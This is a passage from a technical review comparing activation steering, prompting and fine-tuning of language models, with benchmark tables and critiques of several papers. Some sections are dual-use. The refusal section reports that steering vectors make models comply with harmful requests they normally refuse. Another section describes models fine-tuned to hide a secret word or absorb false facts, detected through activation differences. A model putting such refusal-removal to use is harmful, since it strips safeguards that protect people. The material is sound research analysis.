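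The proof depends on such a v₀ existing, which is not certain. J has one row for each token in the vocabulary and one column for each number in the activation, so it has far more rows than columns and may have no exact null vector. J also changes with the prompt, and v₀ would have to be a null vector for every prompt. To estimate how many directions are inert, Venkatesh and Kurapath measured how activations vary across 200 prompts in Llama 3.1 8B, and found substantial variation in only 57 to 63 of 4,096 directions. But the model could still respond to a push in a direction where its activations normally vary little, and they acknowledge that they have not verified that such directions are inert.

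They also tested the claim on behaviour, using Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B and five traits, including formality. For each trait, they computed a steering vector v as the difference in means from 50 pairs of prompts. On 100 new prompts, they compared steering with v against steering with v plus a random perpendicular vector of length 1. They scored the replies with classifiers and compared the scores using Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, treating anything below 0.2 as equivalent. With ten random vectors per trait, the average d for formality was 0.059 in Llama and 0.151 in Qwen, and every trait was below 0.2.

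This is less surprising than the theorem makes it seem, because random directions rarely affect a chosen trait anyway. The formula for v also does no rescaling, so a perpendicular vector of length 1 may be a small addition to a much longer vector.

A further test in the paper's appendix used perpendicular vectors as long as v itself and looked at the scores for the next token, where equivalent vectors should make no difference. The distances for formality were:

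| Comparison | Qwen 2.5 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering and v | 43.7 | 119.1 |
| v and v plus a perpendicular vector | 40.9 | 64.4 |
| v and a random vector | 57.8 | 136.6 |

In Qwen, the supposedly inert addition changed the scores almost as much as steering did. Venkatesh and Kurapath stress that the second row is smaller than the third, but simple geometry predicts that. If v and a random vector shift the scores at right angles to each other, by 43.7 and 40.9, the distance between the two results is

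√(43.7² + 40.9²) ≈ 59.9

which is close to the 57.8 they measured. The same sum for Llama gives 135.4, against 136.6. So the vectors were equivalent in how formal the replies sounded, and not in what the model was about to write.

The paper's most striking comparison is between the difference in means and the first principal component, the direction along which the activations vary most. The cosine similarity between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet their results differed by no more than about 0.25 in Cohen's d on any trait. However, this test compares the vectors only with each other, so two vectors that both barely steer would also show a small difference.

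The paper therefore overstates how strongly its proof and experiments support the idea that steering vectors have large families of exact equivalents. Still, if the company has measured only formality, many vectors fit its measurements. It can say that adding v makes replies more formal, but not that v is the direction in which the model represents formality. Measuring more of the output would rule out some of them.

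Weight updates have the same problem. Doubling B and halving A in a LoRA leaves the product BA unchanged, so neither matrix has a unique meaning on its own. Different products can also make a model's replies equally formal.

### Labels that describe the wrong thing

An SAE feature's label usually describes only what activates the feature. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) shows that a feature can activate on a concept even though steering with it doesn't make the model produce that concept.

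They start by multiplying a feature's direction by the unembedding matrix and listing the 20 tokens with the highest scores. This technique, the logit lens, gives a rough idea of which words the direction favours. Each feature then gets two scores:

- The input score is the share of the tokens that most strongly activate the feature that also appear in its list.
- The output score measures how far a large increase in the feature raises the probability of the listed tokens after the neutral prompt "In my experience,".

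One feature at layer 8 of Gemma 2 has "primary" and its variants at the top of its list. It responds strongly to that word, with an input score of 0.82, but its output score is only 0.000005. Raising it moderately did nothing useful, and raising it a lot made the model repeat "school", as if it were continuing from the word "primary". A feature for "hair" at layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Raising it to a suitable strength produced a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

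Few of the 2,600 features in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, or of the 4,200 in the 9-billion-parameter version, scored high both for reflecting the input and for promoting their own tokens. Features in the first half of the network mostly reflected the input, and those in the last third mostly promoted their own tokens. Features in between scored low on both. Researchers usually steer near the middle, so they may learn little from a list of tokens about the features they are most likely to use.

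Selecting features by output score improved steering. Steered texts contained an average of 0.5 to 0.6 of a feature's listed tokens without a filter, and 1.1 to 1.4 when Arad and colleagues kept only features with an output score of at least 0.9. Dropping the same number of features at random made no significant difference. The test somewhat favours the filter, because the output score and the measure of success use the same token list.

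AxBench is a more independent check, since a language model judges whether the text contains the labelled concept. For the 9-billion-parameter model, keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the average AxBench score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20, and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. These are 1.9-fold and 1.2-fold gains over Arad and colleagues' own unfiltered run. The two- to threefold improvement they report is relative to the lower scores Wu and colleagues had published. The filter drops any concept whose feature scores below 0.1, so the filtered average covers fewer concepts.

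The gap between detecting a concept and causing it may come partly from bad labels. *Steering LLMs?* took its labels from the tags that users of 11 Stack Exchange forums put on their posts. A feature was labelled "baseball", for example, if it was active on posts with that tag and inactive on most others. For the 50 best matches, raising a feature brought its labelled concept into the text almost as well as naming the concept in a prompt did. Removing Arad and colleagues' output score from the selection made only a modest difference. These matches were the strongest out of a very large number, so the typical feature may do worse. Still, a label based on good evidence about what activates a feature can be a fair guide to how the feature affects the text.

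*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found, however, that the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour were not the best ones for steering it, across several methods and tasks. One reason may be that SAEs tend to split a concept among several features, so the feature labelled "formal correspondence" covers only part of what the company wants. The company can check any label by increasing the feature's activation and reading the replies.

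### Explanations that would fit any network

To explain why a behaviour followed, researchers try to show that the model carries out some simpler procedure. The company might propose that its model first decides whether a customer is complaining and then chooses a tone. It could test this by applying the swap experiment behind LoReFT to the part of the activation that is supposed to hold the decision. If the tone changes as expected, the result supports the proposed procedure. Ostermann and colleagues cite this approach, called causal abstraction, as a theoretical basis for steering.

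The test requires a map from activations to the steps of the procedure. Most researchers use a linear map, so each step corresponds to certain directions. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if the map can be any reversible function, then under fairly mild assumptions any procedure for a task fits any network that performs the task.

The crucial assumption is that no two inputs produce the same activation. A sufficiently flexible map can then assign each activation whatever value the procedure requires. The map therefore performs all the computation that the explanation attributes to the network.

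The experiments by Sutter and colleagues went beyond the theorem. They tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on a task in which a sentence introduces two people, one of them gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. With a flexible map, a proposed procedure for this task matched even randomly initialised models on 100% of test cases, although such models cannot perform the task. With a linear map, the match was nearly perfect only for the largest model after full training.

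Testing a flexible map on new data can expose its failure to generalise. Accuracy was low when the test sentences used names absent from the map's training data. Sutter and colleagues therefore suggest that generalisation should be central to judging such explanations, but they have no principled rule for how flexible a map may be.

Steering's success still counts, because a steering vector's effect on the replies can be tested directly and adding one requires no map. Ostermann and colleagues cite the result and fall back on their weaker claim of approximate linearity. That is a reasonable defence of steering as a way to change behaviour, but it gives up most of the claim that steering explains behaviour. The result also matters for elaborate trained edits, because the more computation an edit can perform, the less its success reveals about the model. Even the linear maps sometimes scored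 higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that they had learned part of the task.

### Reading a fine-tuned model through its activations

Fine-tuning a model's weights also changes its activations, and people can examine those with the tools they use for steering. The comparison so far has left this out by treating fine-tuned weights as unreadable.

Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, are one such tool. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes them as differences in means for personality traits, extracted automatically from a written description of the trait. People can add a persona vector to steer the model, or use it to monitor how strongly a trait is present. The textbook also suggests subtracting one to correct an unwanted trait that fine-tuning introduced.

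A vector can measure the effect of training. Suppose the company fine-tunes its model on formal replies and runs the original and fine-tuned versions on the same messages. The average activation moves from (0.5, 2, 1) to (2.5, 2.3, 1), a shift of (2, 0.3, 0). If the formality direction is (1, 0, 0) and the coldness direction is (0, 1, 0), training has moved the model by 2 towards formality and by 0.3 towards coldness. These two numbers summarize part of the effect of billions of weight changes. However, the company can only measure traits for which it has a vector, and the measurement assumes that each direction represents the same trait in both versions.

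*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reads the shift without choosing a trait first. The researchers examined 33 fine-tuned models, based on seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six gave harmful advice, six hid a secret word in a guessing game, and one had acquired a liking for cats from training on number sequences. For each, the researchers ran the original and fine-tuned versions on 10,000 ordinary texts unrelated to the training. At the middle layer, they computed the average difference

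δⱼ = mean of [hⱼ(fine-tuned) − hⱼ(original)]

for each of the first five token positions j. This has the same form as the ideal edit of Adila and colleagues, averaged over texts.

They interpreted δ in two ways. First, they translated it into words using the logit lens and Patchscope, which inserts a scaled δ into a prompt of repeated words so that the model outputs a word for it. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the results included "stocks", "options" and "investments". For the cat-loving model, they included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", although its training data contained only numbers. Second, they added δ back to the fine-tuned model at a higher strength. When asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, a model trained on false facts about baking then wrote about cakes.

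To measure how informative the activation results were, the researchers gave them to a language-model agent and asked it to work out what the training had been for. This agent was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose, and over 30 times as good at identifying specific details, as agents that could only chat with the original and fine-tuned models. Another language model, given the true purpose, graded the answers.

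The traces also affected behaviour. When the researchers removed the shift, the fine-tuned model did worse on its training data and better on unrelated text. They suspect a form of overfitting, in which the model learns a bias towards one subject in all text because every training example shares that subject. Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the traces, although in some cases the model then learned its task less well. The researchers warn that narrowly trained models may be poor stand-ins for models with broader training, such as chat models. A company that trains a model only on replies about parcels would probably leave a readable trace, but might not if it used more varied data.

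### How much of the advantage remains

These methods reduce steering's advantage in interpretability, especially over narrow fine-tuning. The company may even learn more from them than from the name of its own vector, because δ can reveal a subject that nobody meant to teach the model, while "formality" describes what the company intended. The company can examine a steered model in the same way, by comparing its later activations with those of the unsteered model. This would be worthwhile because most of a vector's side effects can't be predicted from its name.

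However, averages can miss changes that depend on the input. Suppose a LoRA shifts complaints by 2 towards formality and advertising copy by 2 away from it. If the company's test texts contain equal numbers of each, the average shift is zero. A constant steering vector avoids this problem at the layer where it acts, because it adds the same shift everywhere. Steering whose strength or direction varies with the text can still have the problem, while some LoRAs reduce to a constant vector and avoid it. The advantage therefore depends on whether the shift is constant, not on whether the method is called steering.

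A single vector is also easier to experiment on. The company can double it, reverse it, remove the part that overlaps with another trait, or replace it with a random direction of the same length, and read the replies each time. It could run the same tests on the rank-8 LoRA, but that LoRA writes along eight directions in each of 224 matrices, so there are 1,792 directions to test, plus their interactions.

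## Measured comparisons of steering, prompting and fine-tuning

Cost, reversibility and interpretability matter little if a method doesn't change the model's replies as intended. In direct comparisons, prompting usually works at least as well as any other method, and edits trained on examples tend to come next. Steering vectors computed by subtraction range from nearly useless to as good as prompting, depending largely on the target behaviour.

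### AxBench

Early tests of steering mostly covered a few methods and a few behaviours. In January 2025, Wu and colleagues introduced AxBench to compare many methods on many concepts. They used the chat versions of Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and sampled 500 concepts from the labels of SAE features at each of two layers in each model. Each method had to make the model include a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in its answers to ordinary instructions. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 training replies that contained it, and the Gemma model supplied 72 ordinary replies.

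A language-model judge gives each reply 0, 1 or 2 for how well it includes the concept (c), how well it follows the instruction (i) and how fluent it is (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean

3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

which counts as zero if any of the three is zero. A fluent and relevant reply without the concept therefore scores 0, while the same reply with a weak mention of it scores 1.5. The lowest possible score above zero is 1, so an average of 0.24 means that at most 24% of replies were acceptable on all three counts.

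For each concept, Wu and colleagues tried every steering vector at 14 strengths on five instructions, then tested the best strength on five others. For prompting, a language model wrote an instruction for each concept. The scores in the table are averages over the two layers tested in each model.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT | 0.71 | 0.77 |
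| Full fine-tuning | 0.68 | Not tested |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference in means | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| SAE feature | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Trained vector | 0.04 | 0.02 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that prompting does best, followed by fine-tuning and then steering. But prompting has a clear lead only on the larger model. On the smaller one it ties with LoReFT, and full fine-tuning, which they tested on only 20 concepts, is close behind.

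The order of the other two families depends on which one LoReFT belongs to. Wu and colleagues count it as fine-tuning, while Ostermann and colleagues count ReFT methods as steering. If LoReFT is steering, the best steering method beats both LoRA and full fine-tuning. Under either classification, a vector computed by subtraction did far worse in the table than any of the established methods.

AxBench also tests how well each method detects a concept in a text. It measures the chance that a text with the concept gets a higher detection score than a text without it. Difference in means did best, at 94%, and a linear probe was almost as good. But the probe's direction scored only 0.10 when Wu and colleagues used it for steering.

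### Training on preferences

The trained vector at the bottom of the table had learned to make replies with the concept more probable. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, argue that this loss is a poor match for chat models, whose developers have already trained them on preferences between replies. Their alternative, Reference-free Preference Steering (RePS), trains on pairs of replies to the same instruction. Let s be the reply with the concept and o the ordinary reply, with |s| and |o| tokens. RePS computes

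Δ = β log p(s) / |s| − log p(o) / |o|

where p is the probability under the steered model, and minimises −log σ(Δ), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). This makes the steered model prefer the reply with the concept.

The weight β is log p₀(o) − log p₀(s), or 1 if that difference is smaller than 1, where p₀ is the probability under the unsteered model. If the ordinary reply is e²⁰ times as probable under that model as the one about the Golden Gate Bridge, β is 20, and training puts 20 times as much weight on raising the probability of the Golden Gate Bridge reply as on lowering that of the ordinary one. An earlier preference method, BiPO, measures both probabilities relative to the unsteered model, which keeps the steered model close to its original behaviour. Wu, Yu and colleagues consider that a disadvantage when the aim is to produce replies the original model would almost never write.

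RePS also trains the same vector w to suppress the concept, by removing whatever part of the activation points along it:

h becomes h − [ReLU(h·w) / ‖w‖²] w

With w = (1, 0, 0), this removal turns (0.5, 2, 1) into (0, 2, 1) and leaves (−0.5, 2, 1) unchanged. A second loss is like the first but with the two replies swapped, so it falls as the ordinary reply becomes more likely relative to the other reply after the removal.

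The experiments tested steering vectors, rank-4 LoRA and rank-4 ReFT on Gemma 2 (2 and 9 billion parameters) and Gemma 3 (12 and 27 billion). They used 72 training pairs per concept, and 100 concepts for the two larger models. RePS beat both BiPO and the standard loss for all three methods at all four model sizes. It considerably narrowed the gap to prompting but did not close it. Since RePS improved LoRA as well as steering vectors, part of steering's deficit in AxBench came from the training loss rather than the kind of edit.

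When used to suppress a concept, RePS matched the standard loss on Gemma 2 and beat it on the larger Gemma 3 models. It also kept working against prompts designed to make the model ignore its instructions, while a written instruction to avoid the concept failed. A company that wants to stop its model from mentioning a competitor may therefore find steering more reliable than a written instruction when customers try to get around the restriction.

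In July 2025, *On representation steering* still described steering methods as performing worse than prompting on AxBench. A year later, Heyman and Vandeputte's every-layer edit, trained on the same kind of data, scored slightly higher than prompting.

### Better labels for sparse autoencoders

*Steering LLMs? Actually, Sparse Autoencoders can outperform simple baselines* is a May 2026 response to AxBench. Its results are more modest than its title suggests. On Gemma 2 9B, SAE features came close to LoRA's AxBench score but scored below prompting.

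The main change was in the labels. AxBench took its labels from a language model, while *Steering LLMs?* kept only the features that best matched Stack Exchange tags. It also used sparser SAEs, different layers, and 20 test instructions for each feature instead of 10. To steer, it set the feature's value fⱼ to a fixed number α, which amounts to

h becomes h + (α − fⱼ)uⱼ

so a token where the feature is already active gets a smaller push.

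In a control experiment that helps separate these changes, the researchers used 100 random features with their old labels. The scores were about as low as in AxBench, and sparsity made little difference, so most of the gain came from choosing other features and labels. The researchers also say that AxBench used one strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues describe choosing a strength for each concept, so this can't explain the difference in scores.

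The comparison with LoRA favours the SAEs in two ways. First, the SAEs were tested on tags such as "baseball", which are easier to work into a reply than many of AxBench's original concepts, on which LoRA was scored. Prompting also scored higher with the tags. Second, the researchers started from features that worked as detectors and asked which tags they matched, whereas the company starts from the behaviour it wants, and its SAE may have no good feature for that behaviour.

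Since these features introduced the concept almost as well as prompting did, most of the remaining gap must come from fluency and relevance. The paper describes feature steering as an exercise in "controlled damage" that will probably be more useful for research than in products.

### From a general trait to an exact word

More specific requests leave a model less freedom in how it responds. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests how this affects steering. Its benchmark, SteerEval, has three levels of detail in each of three domains: personality, sentiment and language features. For personality, a first-level request is to express autonomy. The second level specifies how, for example by presenting decisions as the speaker's own choice. The third requires a particular expression, such as "self-authored".

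Each level of each domain has eight concepts, and each concept has 70 questions for training, 5 for choosing the steering strength and 30 for testing. Every question has one answer that shows the concept and one that doesn't, worded as similarly as possible. GPT-4.1-mini rates the models' replies for concept, instruction and fluency, as in AxBench but on a scale from 0 to 4. The table gives the harmonic mean of these ratings for Gemma 2 9B, averaged over the three domains.

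| Method | General trait | Way of expressing it | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 |
| First principal component | 1.78 | 1.49 | 0.07 |
| Difference in means | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 |
| Vector trained with RePS | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 |
| Instruction | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 |
| Instruction and three examples | 3.02 | 3.22 | 3.12 |

In their text, Xu, Xu and colleagues give somewhat lower averages for the three steering methods, but the pattern is the same. The averages fall from 1.67, 2.76 and 2.94 at the first level to 0.05, 0.07 and 1.72 at the third. They stress that prompting does best overall, but difference in means and RePS match it at the first level. The results for Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B are similar, except that prompting leads at every level when three examples are added to the instruction.

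At the third level, steering with a difference in means did no better than no steering, probably because the two answers in a training pair differ in only a word or two, so the average contains little information about that word. Adding the same vector at every token is also poorly suited to producing a word once. An instruction contains the word, so the model can copy it. Training helps, but RePS still scored only about 1.0 at this level on Qwen and Llama.

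Formality is a general trait, so the company could expect a simple steering vector to work about as well as an instruction. The company should use the prompt for a fixed greeting or a required legal phrase.

### Ten examples for each task

Hsu and colleagues compared CLAS, their method, whose strength varies from token to token, with LoRA and ReFT when training data is scarce. Their 11 tasks include writing in needlessly complex words, solving mathematics problems step by step, translating, and summarising. The prompts never mention the task, so the model has to learn it from ten examples of good replies. All methods use rank-1 edits. GPT-5 mini or an exact-match check scores 50 test replies per task. The table gives average accuracy in per cent on all the tasks except removing refusals, where LoRA and ReFT failed completely.

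| Method | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAS | 58.3 | 86.3 | 83.5 | 88.4 |
| LoRA | 62.4 | 78.8 | 82.9 | 77.9 |
| ReFT | 65.1 | 76.8 | 73.7 | 84.9 |
| Fixed strength | 52.5 | 64.0 | 74.6 | 75.1 |

CLAS leads on the three larger models, but a few tasks account for much of its advantage. On Qwen, CLAS scored 89% on complex vocabulary and LoRA scored 32%, and this task alone accounts for 5.7 points of the 7.5-point gap between them. On Llama 3.1 8B, CLAS's 0.6-point lead over LoRA is too small to be meaningful with 50 replies per task.

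CLAS and the fixed-strength method also had more data, because they take their directions from another 50 to 200 labelled prompts. Hsu and colleagues point out that labels are much cheaper to collect than full replies. The comparison therefore resembles a choice the company might face, but it doesn't show that CLAS makes better use of the same data.

Steering with a fixed strength, the simplest of the four methods, was enough for some tasks. On complex vocabulary, the task most like the company's, it scored 82% averaged over the four models, compared with 77% for CLAS, 52% for ReFT and 37% for LoRA. On step-by-step mathematics, however, it scored only 42%, compared with 76% for CLAS.

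Hsu and colleagues also tried stating the task in the prompt. On the same ten tasks, prompting averaged 86.8% on Qwen, about the same as CLAS. On the 1-billion-parameter Llama it averaged 55.9%, below CLAS and well below ReFT. Much of CLAS's strength relative to prompting comes from one task, refusing toxic requests. On the other nine tasks, prompting scores higher than CLAS by 3.8 points on Qwen and 1.6 points on the small Llama.

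The directions that CLAS uses also detect concepts better than those that LoRA and ReFT learn. Averaged over all layers and tasks, a classifier using only the position along CLAS's direction identified the concept with 93% to 97% accuracy, depending on the model. With the LoRA and ReFT directions, accuracy was 68% to 74%, barely higher than with random directions. CLAS's directions also steered well once training had set the steering strength, unlike the good detectors in AxBench, which steered badly.

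### Refusal and honesty

Steering and prompting differ most on refusal in Hsu and colleagues' results. The table gives averages over the four models for two opposite tasks: refusing toxic requests, and complying with harmful requests that the model would normally refuse.

| Method | Refuses toxic requests | Complies with harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 61% | 9% |
| Written instruction | 54% | 9% |
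| Fixed strength | 95% | 62% |
| CLAS | 95% | 80% |
| LoRA | 96% | 1% |
| ReFT | 97% | 0% |

The instruction didn't help in either direction, and on two of the models it made refusals of toxic requests much less common. Perhaps safety training had fixed this behaviour too firmly for a sentence in the prompt to shift it, though better wording might have done more. Steering both increased and decreased refusals, so a provider can use a vector to make a model more cautious, and anyone with access to the activations can use one to remove its caution.

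With ten examples, models trained with LoRA or ReFT learned to refuse but not to comply. Both methods used rank-1 edits, and the test covered only one small training set, so the result is weak evidence of what fine-tuning can do with more data.

Cui and Chen tested Painless Activation Steering on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using multiple-choice questions about honesty and other behaviours. The method computes a steering vector from the difference between a model's mean activations for right and wrong answers. The best variant for each group of tasks raised accuracy by an average of 10.1 percentage points on ten tests of social bias, 5.2 points on three tests of moral judgement, and 34.8 points on sycophancy and TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. On three tests of knowledge and reasoning, the vectors raised one model's accuracy by about 3 to 7 points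 and made little difference to the other two.

The sycophancy results can't be accepted as reported, because the baseline score and the gain add up to more than 100% for all three models. One model answered 54% of these questions correctly without steering, and the paper reports a gain of 51 points, which would bring it to 105%. The baseline and the gain must come from different questions, or one of them is wrong.

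The questions are also an odd measure of honesty. In the paper's example, a liberal politician asks how much more is needed to ensure equal rights, and the answer counted as correct is "Nothing at all". A model could score well by contradicting every user, which is no more honest than always agreeing. TruthfulQA is a better test, and the largest gains there were 21 to 33 points.

Cui and Chen compared steering with in-context learning, in which the prompt included ten questions the model had answered wrongly. Steering alone was not consistently better than the examples alone. Adding steering to the examples raised scores by 16 to 18 points on sycophancy and TruthfulQA, and by 2 to 4 points on bias and moral judgement. Steering had an advantage because its vectors drew on up to 2,400 training questions, while the prompt contained only ten.

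The comparison with fine-tuning is weaker because Cui and Chen tested only one model, the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna, and relied on a version that other people had fine-tuned on TruthfulQA. Fine-tuning had raised accuracy by 9 points and steering the original model raised it by 22, but a better fine-tuned version might have closed the gap.

### Reliability and generalisation

A method is reliable if it changes nearly any behaviour in the intended direction on nearly every input. It generalises if it also works on inputs unlike those used to build it. An average score can hide failures of both kinds. Suppose the company's vector raises formality by 2 points in 70 of 100 replies and lowers it by 1 point in the other 30. The average gain is 1.1 points, even though 30% of the replies became less formal.

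The comparisons above mostly report averages, but some of their results still show that steering can be unreliable. In AxBench, at least three quarters of the replies steered with a difference in means failed on concept, relevance or fluency, even at the best strength for each concept. Ong and colleagues found that only about 50 of their 67 vectors reliably changed their target behaviour. Results also vary between models. Hsu and colleagues' fixed-strength vectors for avoiding repetition succeeded on 94% of prompts with Llama 3.1 70B and 10% with Qwen. One variant of Painless Activation Steering improved all 15 behaviour tasks on two models, but on the third, a version of Llama that DeepSeek had trained for reasoning, it gave no clear gain in five of the tasks.

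Other methods also fail, and sometimes have the opposite of the intended effect. When Hsu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with ReFT to write personal summaries, its success rate fell from 33% to 9%. LoRA lowered the 70B model's rate on the same task from 40% to 20%. The written instruction that reduced refusals is a similar case. The company should check individual replies whichever method it chooses.

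Most of these tests measure only mild generalisation, because the test questions are new but come from the same source as the training data. Raj found almost no loss of effect on such questions. Cui and Chen used a harder test, in which they removed the answer options from their ten bias tasks, let the models write freely and had GPT-4o judge the answers. Vectors built from multiple-choice questions still improved accuracy on every task, which agrees with Panickssery and colleagues' results on open-ended questions. The company's vector might still work less well on messages about insurance if it was built from messages about parcels, and none of these experiments would have detected that.

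### Why the results disagree

The experiments differ in so many ways that a ranking from one can't settle the result of another.

| Comparison | Models | Training data per behaviour | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AxBench, Wu and colleagues | Gemma 2, 2B and 9B | 144 replies | Prompting leads on 9B; difference in means is far behind |
| RePS, Wu, Yu and colleagues | Gemma 2 and 3, 2B to 27B | 72 pairs of replies | Preference training helps every kind of edit; prompting still leads |
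| *Steering LLMs?* | Gemma 2 9B | Tagged posts, shared by all features | Selected SAE features come close to LoRA's AxBench score |
| SteerEval, Xu, Xu and colleagues | Three models, 7B to 9B | 70 pairs of replies | Steering is close to prompting on general traits and far behind on exact wording |
| CLAS, Hsu and colleagues | Four models, 1B to 70B | 10 replies, plus 50 to 200 labelled prompts for steering | CLAS beats LoRA and ReFT on three models |
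| Painless Activation Steering, Cui and Chen | Three models, 7B to 8B | Up to 2,400 questions | Steering changes behaviour but rarely improves knowledge or reasoning |

The largest disagreement between benchmarks is probably due to the type of request. Steering with a difference in means scored 0.24 out of 2 in AxBench and 3.00 out of 4 on SteerEval's general traits, both with Gemma 2 9B. AxBench's concepts often concern particular words or topics, so they are closer to SteerEval's more detailed levels than to its general traits. AxBench's concepts also rarely fit the question, whereas SteerEval's questions are designed to suit the concept.

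How steering strength is handled can matter as much as the method. AxBench trained a vector at one strength and tested it at others, and it scored 0.02 on Gemma 2 9B. In *Why Steering Works*, a vector trained with the standard loss scored 1.45 on a much smaller AxBench test. The two tests used different concepts, but that alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Wu, Yu and colleagues vary the strength at random during training, and report that this makes both training and tuning much more stable. Searching for the best strength also gives steering an advantage over prompting, since AxBench chose the best of 14 settings for each vector but tested only one version of each instruction.

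Prompting seems to do better relative to fine-tuning on larger models. In AxBench, prompting scored half as high again on the larger Gemma model as on the smaller one, while LoRA scored slightly lower. In Hsu and colleagues' experiments, LoRA and ReFT beat the written instruction on the 1-billion-parameter Llama but trailed it by 8 to 10 points on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen. A model that follows instructions well gains less from training on a handful of examples. However, these models differ in more than size, and the evidence above 9 billion parameters comes from only three models, two Gemma models and one Llama.

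The amount of data affects fine-tuning more than it affects steering or prompting. LoRA and ReFT have to learn both what to do and when to do it from the example replies, so ten examples may be too few. With full training sets, LoRA came close to full fine-tuning in the experiments of Adila and colleagues. CLAS's lead over LoRA may therefore shrink or disappear if the company has thousands of good replies.

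The scores also depend on the judge. *Steering LLMs?* found several replies that plainly matched the requested topic but received a concept score of 0. The harmonic mean magnifies these errors, since a single 0 makes the overall score 0. In a small trial, Danish students rated some aspects of the replies higher than the judge did, but there was no clear sign that the judge was biased towards one steering method over another.

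## One taxonomy from shared functional criteria

Benchmarks that score steering, prompting and fine-tuning side by side assume that all three do the same kind of job. Ostermann and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that steering is a form of adaptation. They propose eight functional criteria for judging any adaptation method, whatever its mechanism. If they are right, we can compare a steering vector, a LoRA and an instruction on the same criteria.

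### The argument step by step

Ostermann and colleagues object to the common assumption that adaptation happens in the weights or in the input, and that activations only change as a result. Their argument has four steps:

1. Adaptation is any systematic method that reliably changes a model's behaviour to meet new requirements.
2. Steering reliably changes behaviour in this way.
3. Steering acts on activations, while fine-tuning acts on weights and prompting acts on the input.
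4. Steering is therefore a form of adaptation, and a distinct one.

The conclusion is that steering is a form of adaptation and that it is distinct from the other methods. The definition and steering's reliability are enough to show the first claim, but the second also depends on where the change is made. Ostermann and colleagues say that the mechanism matters less than the outcome, and where the change is made is part of the mechanism. By their own standard, steering should count as distinct only if their ratings show that it differs from the other methods in what it achieves.

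They also point to growing interest in steering. They ran a simple keyword search on abstracts from the main language-processing conferences and from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The number of abstracts containing "steer" rose from 3 in 2020 to 188 in 2025. In 2025, 1,795 abstracts contained "prompt". These counts don't measure how well steering works.

### What the definition lets in

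Changing the sampling temperature counts as adaptation under the definition because it can reliably meet a requirement, although most people would call it a setting. The software divides every token's score by the temperature, T, before applying softmax. If there are only two tokens, with scores of 2 and 1, the higher-scoring one has a probability of 73% at T = 1. At T = 0.5 the scores become 4 and 2, and that probability rises to 88%. If a company needs the same question to get the same answer every time, a temperature near zero reliably meets that requirement.

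The company could get the same effect by changing the weights, since it could divide the unembedding matrix by T. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) includes calibration among its 48 techniques. One example it gives of calibration is temperature scaling, which adjusts T until the model's confidence matches how often it is right.

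Retrieval fits the definition more easily. The company's software could search this month's price list and place the relevant lines in the prompt. This is prompting in which a program writes part of the prompt. Afdideh and colleagues classify retrieval and prompting under the same mechanism, which they call context injection.

A script that replaces "can't" with "cannot" in finished replies is harder to classify. It makes the text customers see more formal but doesn't change the model's behavior. Afdideh and colleagues exclude output filters and similar controls because these don't change the model's parameters or context. Ostermann and colleagues would need a similar distinction between the model and the software around it.

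The claim about steering is less surprising under a broad definition, though such a definition isn't wrong. One that includes a temperature setting would almost have to include a method that changes activations at every token.

On a strict reading, the word "reliably" in Ostermann and colleagues' definition excludes prompting, because they rate the evidence for its reliability as mixed. It would also exclude a fine-tuning run that failed. Both problems disappear if the definition requires only that someone uses the method to meet a new requirement, and reliability becomes a criterion for comparing methods. Whether a use of a method counts as adaptation then depends on its purpose. A researcher who adds a vector to find out what a layer encodes is not adapting the model, but the company is when it adds the same vector to make the model's replies formal.

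### Whether steering is reliable enough

Ostermann and colleagues cite work in which steering made models more truthful, changed how sycophantic they were, and controlled refusal across prompts and languages. However, in the thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) found that steering works on average, but its effect varies from one sample to the next and is unreliable for many behaviours.

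Braun also found a warning sign that the company can check before it steers anything. Steering is more reliable when the activation differences in the training pairs point in similar directions. In the three-number example, the two pairs of formal and informal texts gave differences of (3, −1, 0) and (1, 1, 0). Their cosine is

(3 × 1 − 1 × 1) / (√10 × √2) ≈ 0.45

so the pairs only partly agree on what formality is. With a few hundred pairs, the company could average this cosine over all of them, and a low value would be a reason to collect cleaner examples.

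How a vector is made also affects how well it steers a model. Gröger and colleagues tested three methods of extracting a vector from activations against constant vectors trained at every layer, using 18 models and nine behaviours, such as answering in French or repeating the input. On a scale from 0 to 1, adherence averaged 0.17 for the best extraction method and 0.68 for the trained vectors. Several of the behaviours require exact output, which suits training better than extraction.

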